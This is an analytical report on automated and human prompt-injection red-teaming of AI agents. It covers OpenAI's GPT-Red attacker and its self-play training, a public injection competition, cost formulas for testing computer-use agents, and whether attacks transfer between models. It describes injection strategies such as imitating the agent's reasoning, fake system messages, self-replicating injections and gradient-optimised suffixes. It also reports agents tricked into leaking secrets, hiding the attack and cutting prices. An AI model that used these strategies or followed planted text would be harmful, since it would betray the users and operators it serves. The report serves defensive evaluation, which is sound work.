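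GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, began as a copy of GPT-5.5. OpenAI then trained it with about as much computing power as it uses for reinforcement learning on its main models. In this training, which OpenAI calls self-play, the attacker and a group of defender models improve together. Each round has the following steps:

1. The training program selects a user task, a defender and a place where an outsider could write, such as the body of an email.
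2. It gives GPT-Red a goal, such as sending a secret key to an outside address, along with some information about the task.
3. GPT-Red tests drafts on the defender and submits one of them.
4. If the submitted attack breaks the rules, GPT-Red receives a reward of 0.
5. Otherwise, the program inserts the attack and lets the defender continue from that point.
6. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task.

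The program then updates both models. Because the defender also has to complete the user's task, it can't do well simply by refusing everything.

To test a draft, GPT-Red saves it in a file and passes the file to a querying tool. The tool runs the defender and returns a record of the run, comments from judge models, and the probabilities the defender assigned to each piece of text. GPT-Red can also write programs that test many versions of a draft at once. In one exercise, the defender had to protect a secret PIN, and GPT-Red found it by repeatedly narrowing down the possibilities.

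Wallace and colleagues measured the value of this feedback with an untrained attack model on text-only tasks. They compared independent attempts with the same number of successive attempts that could each build on the last. The successive attempts had a higher ASR, and the gap was largest when the attack model could make many queries.

During self-play, the attack success rate rose when the attacker discovered a new strategy and fell as the defender learned to resist it. The attacker began with simple attempts to override instructions and moved on to more elaborate deceptions later in training. Later versions of the attacker were also better at breaking almost every version of the defender, which suggests that they could still exploit older weaknesses as they learned to exploit new ones.

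Most of GPT-Red's environments use text, including web searches, email, calendars and programming tools. In the computer-use environments, the defender navigates using screenshots. GPT-Red may change one region of a web page, such as a banner advertisement or a block of comments. It must submit an image, which it makes with OpenAI's image generator and can revise first. In related environments, it replaces images in search results or documents, but must preserve the facts that the user needs.

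Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on images and multi-turn attacks than on other material. They report no separate ASR for the screenshot environments, so it is unclear how well GPT-Red attacks computer-use agents through screenshots.

### Why one defender narrowed the attacks

In OpenAI's early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow group of strategies because of how it was rewarded. Suppose one technique succeeds 60% of the time against the defender and every other technique succeeds 10% of the time. The attacker earns the most reward by always using the first technique, and each success makes it more likely to use it again.

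Now suppose there are three defenders, each vulnerable to a different technique that succeeds 60% of the time, while the other techniques succeed 10% of the time. An attacker that always uses the same technique succeeds (60% + 10% + 10%) / 3, or about 27% of the time. One that first finds out which defender it faces can succeed 60% of the time, so training now rewards investigation and a wider range of attacks. When OpenAI trained an early version against nine fixed defenders, it found attacks that suited particular models and often failed on the others.

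Training the attacker against a fixed defender caused similar problems. The attacker did well against the model it trained on but worse against others, and it was more likely to repeat itself. RL-Hammer also adapts its style to its target. *Heads of Security* (2026) compares injections for two goals from attackers trained against different defences. Attackers trained against one defence wrote long, repetitive injections, while those trained against the other wrote shorter ones claiming that the agent already had permission.

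An attacker trained on one agent may test that agent's main weakness well but cover its other weaknesses poorly. Training the attacker on more agents helps only if those agents have different weaknesses.

### The public competition

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on scenarios from a large public competition, which is also the best available record of how well human attackers perform. Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran the three-week event in late 2025 with several AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people competed for a share of $40,000 in prizes and made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

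The competition had 41 scenarios: 18 with text tools, 15 with coding agents and 8 with computer-use agents. Entrants saw the conversation so far and knew which harmful action they had to cause. Their text went in one fixed place, and they could make repeated attempts before submitting an attack for scoring. The organisers hid the models' names, asked providers to switch off separate safety filters, and disabled extended reasoning for most models.

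Entrants also had to keep the attack hidden from the user. A program usually checked whether the agent had performed the harmful action, and a language model scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on whether it concealed the attack. Some scenarios also required the agent to give a false explanation. The scoring model didn't receive the planted text, which made it harder for an injection to influence the score. Seven scenarios used only the check on the agent's actions.

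This rule considerably changes the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro performed the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also met the rule on its reply, giving a final ASR of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 had a final ASR of 0.5%, and only 24% of its harmful actions met the rule, so it must have performed the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. Gemini was 17 times as vulnerable as Opus by final ASR, but only about eight times as vulnerable by harmful actions.

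The ASR also varied with the type of agent:

| Type of agent | Scenarios | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Text tools | 18 | 4.82% |
| Computer use | 8 | 3.13% |
| Coding | 15 | 2.51% |

The computer-use scenarios included only the 10 models that could read images. They used simple web pages, such as a booking system or a content moderation dashboard, with the planted text in a sidebar, an advertisement or a similar place. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2% of the time on these pages, almost double the 8.9% with text tools. For Claude Opus 4.5, the rate was 1.1% on these pages and 0.6% with text tools. Results from text tools can therefore understate the risk for a computer-use agent, even though the average success rate across all models was lower in the computer-use scenarios.

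People broke many scenarios even when few of their attempts succeeded. Entrants succeeded in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, but they broke it at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. They broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. For every model, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that people were running out of attacks.

Dziemian and colleagues used language models to sort the attempts into 27 strategies. Many attempts imitated something the agent might trust, such as its own reasoning, a system message or an earlier exchange with the user. Others offered rewards, threatened punishment, invented an emergency or presented the situation as a simulation. Imitating the agent's reasoning had the highest ASR (4.3%), and emotional appeals had the lowest (1.6%). These figures are weak evidence about which strategy works best, because a typical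 attempt combined about four strategies and skilled entrants may have preferred different ones from beginners.

Human red-teamers also repeated themselves. One entrant had 63 saved successes in 21 scenarios with a single template that presented the situation as a simulation. The 50 most active entrants produced about 88% of the activity, so the results mainly reflect the habits of a small group.

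### GPT-Red compared with people

According to OpenAI's July 2026 announcement, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios in OpenAI's copy of the competition, compared with 13% for people. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios or goals. OpenAI describes the competition's attacks as based on function calls (requests to text tools) and gives no separate result for the eight computer-use scenarios, so the comparison is evidence about text tools.

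It is hard to tell what the 13% measures, because OpenAI doesn't explain how it calculated the figure. In the competition's main rounds, people broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 35% of scenarios, the lowest share for any model. The share for GPT-5.1, which joined only for the second main round, must therefore have been at least 35%. The 13% can't be the share of individual attempts that succeeded either, since no model exceeded 8.5% on that measure. OpenAI may have used different scenarios or scoring, or it may have replayed saved human attacks, most of which people had written for other models.

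GPT-Red would still have a large lead if the human figure were 35%, but 84% against 35% is a much smaller gap than 84% against 13%. The two sides also had different access to the defender:

| | People in the competition | GPT-Red |
|---|---|---|
| Before writing | The full conversation and the exact harmful action | A goal, the content it can edit and usually the user's latest message |
| After a draft | The agent's response, with scoring on request | Often the full run, token probabilities and judges' comments |
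| Method of testing | A web page | A querying tool and programs that test many drafts |
| Experience of the target | A model with a hidden name | Training against many OpenAI models |

OpenAI's other results suggest that this access to the defender accounts for part of the gap and training for another part. GPT-5.5 performed about as well as people when it wrote a single attack without querying the defender. With the querying tool it did much better, despite having no special training for the task, and GPT-Red did better still. Nobody has published a test in which people had the same tools as GPT-Red, so it is unknown how much of the gap is due to the people themselves.

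Another test, with ten data-theft tasks, gives a fairer measure of what attack training adds. GPT-Red and a GPT-5.5 without that training used the same software to attack a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini. Each attacker could choose which task to try next and apply lessons from one task to another. Over three runs each, both made similar progress on the easier tasks. GPT-5.5 then stalled, while GPT-Red kept finding attacks on the harder ones. The agent worked through a command line, so the test didn't cover graphical interfaces. It also included no human red-teamers.

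GPT-Red also attacked a real agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office and talked to customers through Slack, a workplace messaging service. After practising on a close simulation, it persuaded the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order another expensive item and offer it at the same price, and cancel a customer's order. This shows that its attacks can work beyond a benchmark, although few people outside OpenAI would have such an accurate simulation to practise on.

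### What GPT-5.6's resistance means

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. On the copied competition scenarios, GPT-Red's ASR against the new model was below 4%. This is an average over individual attempts, so it isn't directly comparable with the 84% of scenarios in which GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1. The test also left out the safety checks that surround the model in a real product, and their absence should make attacks easier.

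The result is good evidence that GPT-5.6 learned to resist GPT-Red, but weaker evidence that it can resist an attacker that works differently. Wallace and colleagues partly addressed this by testing GPT-5.6 on material kept out of its training. They trained it on the weaker half of one set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back some sets of tasks and all of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted 89% of attacks in the easiest of these tests and just over 50% in the hardest, though OpenAI warns that some of the apparent failures in the hardest test may come from scoring errors.

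GPT-5.6 also resisted every saved human attack from the competition, although the scoring program wrongly recorded one as a success. But these attacks were fixed texts that people had written for earlier models.

The table shows which of these results apply to agents that operate a screen.

| Test | Interface | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | Text tools | ASR of 72% to 100% against the models it trained on |
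| OpenAI's Atlas attacker | Graphical browser | Successful examples, but no published ASR |
| GPT-Red on competition scenarios | Text tools | Success in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1 |
| GPT-Red on GPT-5.6 | Text tools | ASR below 4% |
| GPT-Red on ten data-theft tasks | Command line | More successes than GPT-5.5 |
| GPT-Red with screenshots | Graphical | No separate ASR |
| People in the competition | Graphical | ASR of 3.13% in eight scenarios |

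### Whether automated attackers can replace people

OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, from the period of its o1 models, reported that automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work. GPT-Red's results suggest that large-scale training has reduced this problem. GPT-Red can also work through far more draft attacks than a team of people, which helps because developers need large numbers of attacks to train their models.

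The evidence that GPT-Red finds attacks people would miss is less clear. Its best-known discovery is planted text that imitates the defender's own reasoning. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models*, OpenAI's team said it had never seen this class of attack before. GPT-Red did not copy the technique from a person, but Dziemian and colleagues counted nearly 14,000 attempts in the competition that used the same idea, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers discovered it at about the same time.

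A second example is an injection that makes an agent perform a harmful task and also copy the planted text into its outgoing emails or files, where another agent might read it. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-Red found such attacks in simulated tools in June 2026 and that OpenAI called the type new. OpenAI's examples showed one agent copying the text, but not a chain of agents spreading it. Dziemian and colleagues cite 2024 research on injections that spread between agents, so the general idea predates GPT-Red's finding.

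Red-teaming also requires someone to decide which products to examine, where an outsider could plant text, what would harm the user, and whether an apparent success is real. OpenAI makes several of these decisions in its training program before GPT-Red starts work. GPT-Red's 84% measures how well it searches within scenarios that people had already designed, and is no evidence of whether it would have thought of those scenarios itself.

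OpenAI likewise says in a footnote to its comparison that the result doesn't mean GPT-Red is better than people in every respect, because people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red doesn't cover. OpenAI continues to use human and outside testers alongside it. The company keeps GPT-Red internal to prevent misuse, so independent testers can't use it to check other developers' agents.

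For text tools, a trained attack model can probably take over much of the human work of rewording an attack until it succeeds. The case is weaker for computer-use agents, because OpenAI has published no comparison with people on a graphical interface and GPT-Red has had less training with images. A developer who replaced human testers for computer-use agents would be relying on results from a different kind of agent. It would be more sensible for people to look for new places and kinds of harm, and for the attack model to then search each one thoroughly.

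## What it costs to find an attack

Testing an attack on a computer-use agent costs far more than writing one. Xiong and colleagues paid about two cents for each planted comment their attacking model wrote, and about $5 for each run of Claude Opus 4.8 on a task with a comment in place. The price of a run limits how many cases a tester can include and how many attempts each case gets, and it affects whether anyone repeats the test. For example, bringing the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the attack success rate down to 0.1% takes about 3,700 runs without a successful attack, which would cost about $18,500 at $5 a run.

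### What the cost includes

A tester pays some costs once and others on every attempt:

C = F + Σ (sⱼ + vⱼ + wⱼ + eⱼ)

C is the total cost. F is the fixed cost of building the test environment and, if one is used, training an attack model. For attempt j, sⱼ is the cost of preparing the machine and planting the text, vⱼ is the cost of running the victim agent, wⱼ is the cost of writing the attack and studying earlier failures, and eⱼ is the cost of scoring the result. The sum covers every attempt on every case.

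If the attacks break B cases, then:

Cost per broken task = C / B

This includes the money spent on cases that never broke, which is often most of the total.

Fixed costs can exceed all other costs. Experts spent more than 1,000 hours writing the 300 tasks in the OS-Blind benchmark. At an assumed wage of $50 an hour, that is more than $50,000, enough for 10,000 runs at $5 each. The published figures below exclude this kind of work.

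### Why graphical agents are expensive to test

Rong and colleagues timed ConArtist, which adapts its deception while the agent works, on agents that use a screen and agents that use software tools. The table shows the average minutes per case, with up to three attempts allowed.

| Part of the work | Tools | Screen |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the environment | About 0 | 11.0 |
| Planting the text | About 0 | 13.5 |
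| Running the victim agent | 0.97 | 20.9 |
| Writing and revising the attack | 0.88 | 6.6 |
| Scoring | About 0 | About 0 |
| Total | 1.85 | 52.0 |

The screen-based cases took 28 times as long as the tool-based ones. Nearly half of that time was spent preparing the machine and planting the text. Setup for the tool-based cases only involved changing some local data, but for the screen-based cases it involved starting a virtual machine and working through its interface. The victim agent was also much slower because it had to process screenshots and wait for the screen to respond.

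The cost per case rose as well:

| Victim agent | Tools | Screen |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.08 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | $0.09 | Not tested |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | $0.09 | $0.92 |
| GPT-5.4 | $0.12 | $2.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Not tested | $4.42 |

For the two models that appear in both columns, a screen-based case cost about 10 times as much on Qwen and 22 times as much on GPT-5.4. More resistant agents also cost more to break. ConArtist broke 16 of the 24 screen-based cases on Qwen, at about $1.40 each, but only 4 on Claude Sonnet 5.5, at about $26.50 each.

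Long running times help explain why results for graphical agents often come from small samples. At the average times above, the 24 screen-based cases took nearly 21 hours in total, while the 576 tool-based cases took less than 18.

Ordinary tasks without an attack are slow too. In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025), a run of a GPT-5 agent cost $0.72 and took 15 minutes on average, with a median of about 10 minutes. Similar runs, used to collect training data in *CUA-Universe* (2026), averaged 5 minutes, including the reset. Each virtual machine there needs four processor cores and no graphics chip, so a 128-core server can run 32 at once. In practice, the server finished about 10,000 runs in 1.3 to 1.5 days, compared with 35 days for one virtual machine. Running machines in parallel saves time, but the tester still pays for every model call.

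### A worked example

Xiong and colleagues estimate that one pass through their 50 forum cases costs about $250 on Claude Opus 4.8, $150 on Opus 4.6 and $25 on Gemini 3.5 Flash. These figures cover the victim agent's runs, and writing the attacks adds about $1 per pass. But their method, SIR, can try each case up to 10 times, so its results cost more than one pass.

The cost per broken task can be estimated from the published averages, with these assumptions:

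- A run costs one-fiftieth of a pass, or $5 on Opus 4.8 and $0.50 on Gemini, whether or not the attack succeeds.
- SIR stops working on a case after its first success and uses all 10 attempts on every case it never breaks.
- Each attack costs $0.02 to write.
- Analysing a failed attempt costs $0.20, and SIR analyses every failure, including the tenth.
- Staff time, hosting and the construction of the benchmark cost nothing.

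In the cases it broke, meaning those with a joint success, SIR needed an average of 3.2 runs on Opus 4.8 and 2.7 on Gemini.

| | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Cases broken | 12 | 14 |
| Runs on those cases | 12 × 3.2 ≈ 38 | 14 × 2.7 ≈ 38 |
| Runs on the other cases | 38 × 10 = 380 | 36 × 10 = 360 |
| Cost of all runs | $2,090 | $199 |
| Writing attacks | $8 | $8 |
| Analysing failures | $81 | $77 |
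| Total | About $2,180 | About $284 |
| Cost per broken task | About $182 | About $20 |

These results are approximate because the prices are. On Opus 4.8, about 91% of the runs were on cases that SIR never broke. The agent's runs made up 96% of the cost on Opus 4.8 but only 70% on Gemini, where analysing a failure costs almost half as much as another run.

The analysis still saves more than it costs. Without it, SIR broke only 5 cases on Opus 4.8 and 4 on Gemini within 10 attempts. The 45 unbroken Opus cases would have used 10 attempts each, or 450 runs. The cost per broken task on Opus 4.8 would have been between $457 and $502, depending on how quickly the other five broke. The same calculation gives $60 to $65 on Gemini.

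The expense also affects the quality of the evidence. Xiong and colleagues say cost limited how many rounds, repetitions and benchmarks they could try. For example, repeating the Opus 4.8 experiment with the cases in five different orders would cost nearly $11,000.

### Cheap attacks and thorough tests

This table uses the same assumptions for a rough comparison with the older methods. It counts only the victim agent's runs and shows the number of broken cases in brackets.

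| Method | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | $19 (8) | $125 (2) | No successes |
| StepJack | $30 (5) | $42 (6) | $4 (7) |
| MUZZLE | $191 (7) | $607 (4) | $80 (3) |
| SIR | $29 (27) | $174 (12) | $14 (14) |

By this measure, the fixed template is cheaper than SIR on both Claude models, although it finds far fewer successful attacks. It makes only one attempt per case, so it spends nothing on further attempts at the harder ones. The table's low figure for StepJack leaves out the cost of its preparation on a separate agent. A low cost per broken task can therefore mean that a method is efficient or that it stops early, and readers need the number of broken cases to tell which.

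### How success grows with the budget

A tester can plot ASR@k, the share of cases broken within k attempts, against the money spent. To see what shape to expect, suppose that every attempt costs c and has the same independent chance p of success, and that the tester stops after a success. With a limit of k attempts:

Expected attempts per case = (1 − (1 − p)^k) / p

Dividing the expected number of runs per case by the expected ASR@k, 1 − (1 − p)^k, and multiplying by c gives an expected cost of c / p per broken case, whatever the run limit k. If p is 10% and a run costs $5, each broken case costs $50 on average, even though the ASR@k curve flattens as fewer cases remain. In practice, the easy cases usually break first, so later successes cost more. A method that learns from its failures can counter this increase.

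ConArtist's results on Qwen3.5-Plus show both patterns. On the screen-based cases, its success rate rose from 54.17% after one attempt to 62.50% after two and 66.67% after three. On the tool-based cases, it rose from 15.63% to 22.40% and then 32.12%. The table uses these rates and those for MUZZLE to give the number of attempts needed for each new success, assuming that testing on a case stops once an attack succeeds.

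| Attempt | ConArtist, screen | MUZZLE, screen | ConArtist, tools | MUZZLE, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.8 | 3.4 | 6.4 | 13.4 |
| Second | 5.5 | 8.5 | 12.5 | 19.7 |
| Third | 9.0 | No success in 15 | 8.0 | 15.8 |

In the screen-based cases, each new success took more attempts than the last, but these figures rest on very few successes. The figures for the tool-based cases are more reliable, and they show that the third attempt was more productive than the second for both methods. The three-attempt limit therefore ended the search while it was still finding new attacks at a good rate.

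SIR also needed fewer runs than MUZZLE to break a case for the first time:

| Average runs to first success | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIR | 1.2 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| MUZZLE | 2.1 | 6.3 | 4.3 |

These averages include only the cases that each method broke, which normally favours a method that breaks only the easiest ones. SIR had the lower averages even though it broke more cases.

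Low averages like these might suggest that a small budget is enough, and *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for defences against injection, argues this for searches guided by feedback. Its search starts from a text that already works somewhere, revises it after diagnosing a failure, and must switch strategy when it stops improving, so it wastes few attempts. *RedCodeAgent* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) provides some support from attacks on coding agents. There, 91.1% of successful attacks took no more than four steps, counting both queries to the victim agent and uses of attack tools. Stopping every search at four steps would have lowered the attack success rate only from about 72% to 66%.

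A small budget misses the attacks that are hardest to find, and those may matter most for an agent that already resists the easy ones. The coding agents that Guo and colleagues attacked were fairly easy to break, but on Opus 4.8, 38 of the 50 cases withstood all 10 of SIR's attempts. Nobody knows how many would have broken after 20 or 50 attempts.

### Why equal attempts can have unequal costs

To compare two attack methods fairly, researchers often give each the same number of attempts. Xiong and colleagues allowed SIR and MUZZLE up to 10 full runs each per case. Before each run, however, the version of MUZZLE they used could test up to 10 drafts on the victim's model alone, or up to 100 drafts per case. SIR made about four model calls to write each attack and two to analyse each failure. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that setting the same limit on full runs doesn't equalise model calls,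 text processed or time.

*Divide and Inject* (2026) compares two attack searches, AdaLCPI and one modelled on an earlier attack called Trojan Hippo. After each had tried the same number of candidate attacks, AdaLCPI reached an average attack success rate of 61.4% and the other reached 32.8%. But AdaLCPI processed much longer texts, so each candidate may have cost more, and the paper does not claim that AdaLCPI is cheaper. The better method can also depend on the budget. Against GPT-4.1, the Trojan Hippo search led at first, and AdaLCPI caught up later.

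Learning from earlier attempts can make testing slower. Successive attempts succeeded more often in the tests by Wallace and colleagues, but independent ones can run at the same time. If each attempt takes 5 minutes, 10 independent attempts on separate machines take 5 minutes, while 10 successive attempts take at least 50. SIR limits parallel runs further because it makes a lesson from one case immediately available to the next. If its 418 runs on Opus 4.8 took 5 minutes each and had to happen in order, they would take about 35 hours. Sharing lessons only at the end of each round would let all the cases in a round run at the same time, but Xiong and colleagues have not tested whether this works as well.

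The attacking model may also have to reread its earlier failures. If it reads the full record of every previous run before each new attempt, it reads 45 records over 10 attempts (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 9), compared with nine if it reads only the latest record each time. SIR limits this reading by using short summaries of failed runs.

Some published prices cover only a small part of the work. *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) reports costs of about a hundredth of a cent per case for several attack methods, but this includes only the model that writes the final attack. It excludes the models that analyse failures and choose strategies, the computing time for earlier practice rounds, and the victim agent. The paper counts victim runs and attacker calls separately, and it recommends recording what each victim run was for and which part of the method used the result. Readers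 can use that record to check whether a supposedly one-attempt method had adapted to the test cases.

### Training an attack model or searching each time

SIR has no training cost, but testers must pay for a new search for each agent they examine. A trained attack model costs far more at the start, although OpenAI has not published a dollar figure for GPT-Red's production-scale training.

*CUA-Gym* (2026) gives some idea of how much compute it might take to train an attacker on a graphical interface, although it trains ordinary computer-use agents. It used 2,000 virtual machines at once. A five-day run took 23,040 GPU-hours for the smaller of its two models and 61,440 for the larger, mostly because of the time spent running the agent on tasks.

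A cheaper one-off option is to search for a good attack program without training a model. *AgenticRed* (2026) does this for text prompts that make chatbots produce harmful answers. Its search took five days and 360 GPU-hours and cost an estimated $500 to $1,000, or roughly $1.40 to $2.80 per GPU-hour. At the same rates, CUA-Gym's smaller run would cost $32,000 to $64,000, excluding virtual machines, though its hardware may be priced differently.

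Training an attacker makes financial sense if the tester will use it often enough:

Broken tasks needed = training cost / saving per broken task

Suppose training costs $64,000 and halves the cost of breaking a task on Opus 4.8, from $182 to $91. The attacker would have to break about 700 tasks before the training saved money. On Gemini, where training would save only $10 per task, the attacker would have to break 6,400. A company that needs thousands of attacks to train its own models could easily reach those numbers, but an outside tester with 50 cases could not.

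The price of graphical runs may also explain why researchers have mostly trained attack models on text tools. One pass through RL-Hammer's training data, with eight injections for each of 310 goals, takes 2,480 runs. At $5 each on Opus 4.8, the runs would cost $12,400, and against a strong agent the attack model would learn nothing from most of them.

### Ways to save money, and what they miss

A tester can replace real websites and apps with simpler copies. In *GUI-GENESIS* (2026), this reduced the time for one interaction from 4.8 seconds to 0.4. A complete run became only about twice as fast, falling from 13.6 minutes to 6.1, because the agent's model still needed time to choose each action. The paper estimates that using real environments and a model as judge would add $28,000 to the cost of 12,000 runs. At half a cent per judgement, the judge accounts for only $60 of this, and most of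 the rest is device rental. However, a simpler copy may leave out pop-ups, delays or notifications that affect what a real agent does.

Screening drafts as text is cheaper still. As in MUZZLE, the tester first shows each draft to the agent's model alone, then runs the full agent only on the drafts that look promising. Suppose 5 out of 100 drafts would work on the full agent, and each full run costs $5. Testing all 100 would cost $500, or $100 per success. If screening passes 4 of the working drafts and 16 of the others, the tester needs only 20 full runs and pays $25 per success, plus a small amount for screening.

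Text screening can reject a draft that would have worked, and that draft may represent a whole class of attacks. Screening can't show whether an agent would notice the planted text in a screenshot, scroll past it or follow it several steps later. It also bypasses any checks in the harness, so it may pass drafts that the finished product would block. Xiong and colleagues counted a MUZZLE attack as successful only after a full run, which catches drafts that wrongly passed screening but not good drafts that were rejected.

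Testers can also skip the part of the task before the agent encounters the attack, as GPT-Red's training does. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar test by Gray Swan, which recorded 85 runs of coding and personal agents. Gray Swan's attack model wrote an injection for each recording, and the tested model continued from where the injection appeared. Every attack had a goal the agent could achieve in a single turn.

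This saves many steps, but it can't show whether the agent would have reached the planted text. In the phone tests described earlier, agents missed 12% to 23% of attacks in fixed places. A one-turn goal also excludes harm that develops slowly, and in OpenART the median attack took 37 further actions to have an unsafe effect. The tested model also continues from a history that another model produced. The Beam report warns that this can cause unexpected behaviour and that Gray Swan trained its attacker against Claude models. Both are reasons for caution when comparing different companies' models.

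The tester can also allow fewer attempts per case. On Opus 4.8, lowering SIR's limit from 10 runs to 5 would have cut the total cost by almost half, to less than $1,200, but it could have missed up to five of the 12 vulnerabilities found. The 12 successful searches took an average of 3.2 runs each, or about 38 in total, so at most five of them can have needed more than five runs. The cost per broken task would have fallen to between $99 and $166.

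The most common way to cut costs is to stop at the first success, which is sensible when testers only need to know whether a case can break. But one success doesn't show how reliably an attack works or how many other attacks would also succeed, and continuing the search can be expensive. Damianakis and Psounis set a limit of 529 attempts per case for AutoPI, which is practical for text tools. On a graphical agent at $5 a run, that limit would cost up to $2,645 per case, or about $132,000 for 50 cases.

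## Whether attacks carry over to a new agent

When a developer releases a new model, testers want to reuse earlier attacks instead of running another search. Researchers call it transfer when an attack found on one agent or task also works on another. They use the word for four different things: reusing the exact text of an attack, a written strategy for composing new text, a search procedure, or an already trained attack model.

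| What the tester reuses | What it requires of the new agent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text | One run per case | The fixed template in Liao and colleagues' benchmark |
| Written strategy | One run per case, after a language model has written text for that case | SIR's library of principles |
| Search procedure | Repeated runs, with a record of each | MUZZLE |
| Trained attack model | Usually repeated queries, and sometimes more training | GPT-Red |

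Attack text and strategies take little effort to try on a new agent. A search procedure works on almost any agent, but only because the tester runs the search again each time. A claim that an attack "generalises" therefore means little unless the researchers say whether they reused the text, the strategy or the search procedure.

### Exact text

Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, tested whether attack text tuned to one model carries over to others. The tests ran in AgentDojo, where agents use text tools instead of a screen. One method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), needs access to the model's weights. It surrounds the attacker's instruction with 30 tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. It then repeatedly swaps those tokens to make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing, which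 produces text that is mostly gibberish.

They tuned these strings on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and ran them unchanged on seven other models. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on 20 pairs of a user task and an attacker goal.

| Model | Text tuned to one task | Text tuned to many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the source | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
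| Qwen3-235B with extended reasoning | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Below 2% | Below 2% |

Text tuned to many tasks started with a lower success rate, but its rate fell less on the larger Qwen models. Neither kind of text worked well outside the Qwen family, even though the researchers had chosen pairs on which the source attack worked.

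Readable attacks also become less effective as models change. When OpenAI trained an early GPT-Red against nine fixed models and tried the attacks developed against each model on the other eight, many failed. Wallace and colleagues later replayed attacks from GPT-Red's main training run on GPT models it had not trained against, and the attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on the earlier GPT-5 models as on later ones. GPT-5.6 resisted every saved human attack from the public competition, but OpenAI reports only that the ASR of GPT-Red's new attacks was below 4%. Replaying only the saved attacks would not have revealed any remaining weakness.

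In the competition, Dziemian and colleagues tested attacks across all 13 models and 41 scenarios, and found general strategies that worked in 21 of the scenarios and on several model families. They warn that entrants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another, which may make transfer look more common than it is.

The organisers also published 95 attacks that worked on Qwen and on none of the closed models. They selected the attacks for this property, so their number does not measure how often transfer fails. The selection also makes the public set less useful, because an agent built on one of those closed models should pass a test made from these attacks, whatever its other weaknesses. The organisers keep a set of 2,679 successful attacks private and offer to run it on request.

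### Written strategies

An attack strategy may last longer than a specific text because a language model can write new wording for each case. Xiong and colleagues tested this with two principles, labeled P9 and P10, that SIR had learned from failed attacks on Claude Opus 4.6. They added each principle separately to SIR's original library, switched off further learning, and attacked two models that had not been used to discover the principles. Each condition allowed up to 10 attempts on each of 50 cases, and the brackets give 95% Wilson intervals.

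| Victim model | Original library | With P9 | With P10 | Full search with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10% (4–21) | 16% (8–29) | 14% (7–26) | 24% (14–37) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8% (3–19) | 18% (10–31) | 12% (6–24) | 28% (18–42) |

The improvements are between two and five extra cases. In the most favourable split, P9 gained five cases on Gemini and lost none, and a result at least that one-sided would occur by chance 6.3% of the time. None of the four differences can therefore pass the usual 5% threshold by itself. But all four are in the same direction, and P9 alone supplied about half of the gain from a fresh search with feedback (three of seven extra cases on Opus 4.8 and five of ten on Gemini).

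The evidence that attacks carry over to new tasks is better. SIR learned its principles while attacking agents setting up a browser extension or a terminal shortcut. Xiong and colleagues then froze the whole library and tried it once on each of 50 cases in which the user wanted to install the termcolor package, as in the forum example.

| Victim model | Original library | With learned principles |
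|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 12% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6% | 26% |

With the learned principles, successes on Gemini rose from 3 to 13. Even if the principles lost all three original successes and gained 13 new ones, chance would produce a split this uneven only 2.1% of the time. The gain of four on Opus 4.8 could easily be luck. All 50 cases share one user task, so they provide less information than 50 unrelated cases.

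Reusing attacks also cost less per broken case. At about $5 a run, the single pass on Opus 4.8 cost about $250 and broke 10 cases, or about $25 each. The full search, which used a different set of tasks, cost about $182 per broken case. The $25 figure leaves out the cost of building the library, which a tester could spread over many later agents.

In this test, the planted text was always a forum comment in the same place, and the language model that wrote it was given the user's exact request. A real attacker could not count on either condition. Rong and colleagues withheld the request when they tested the version of ConArtist that chooses from strategies learned in advance, without any record of what the victim agent is doing.

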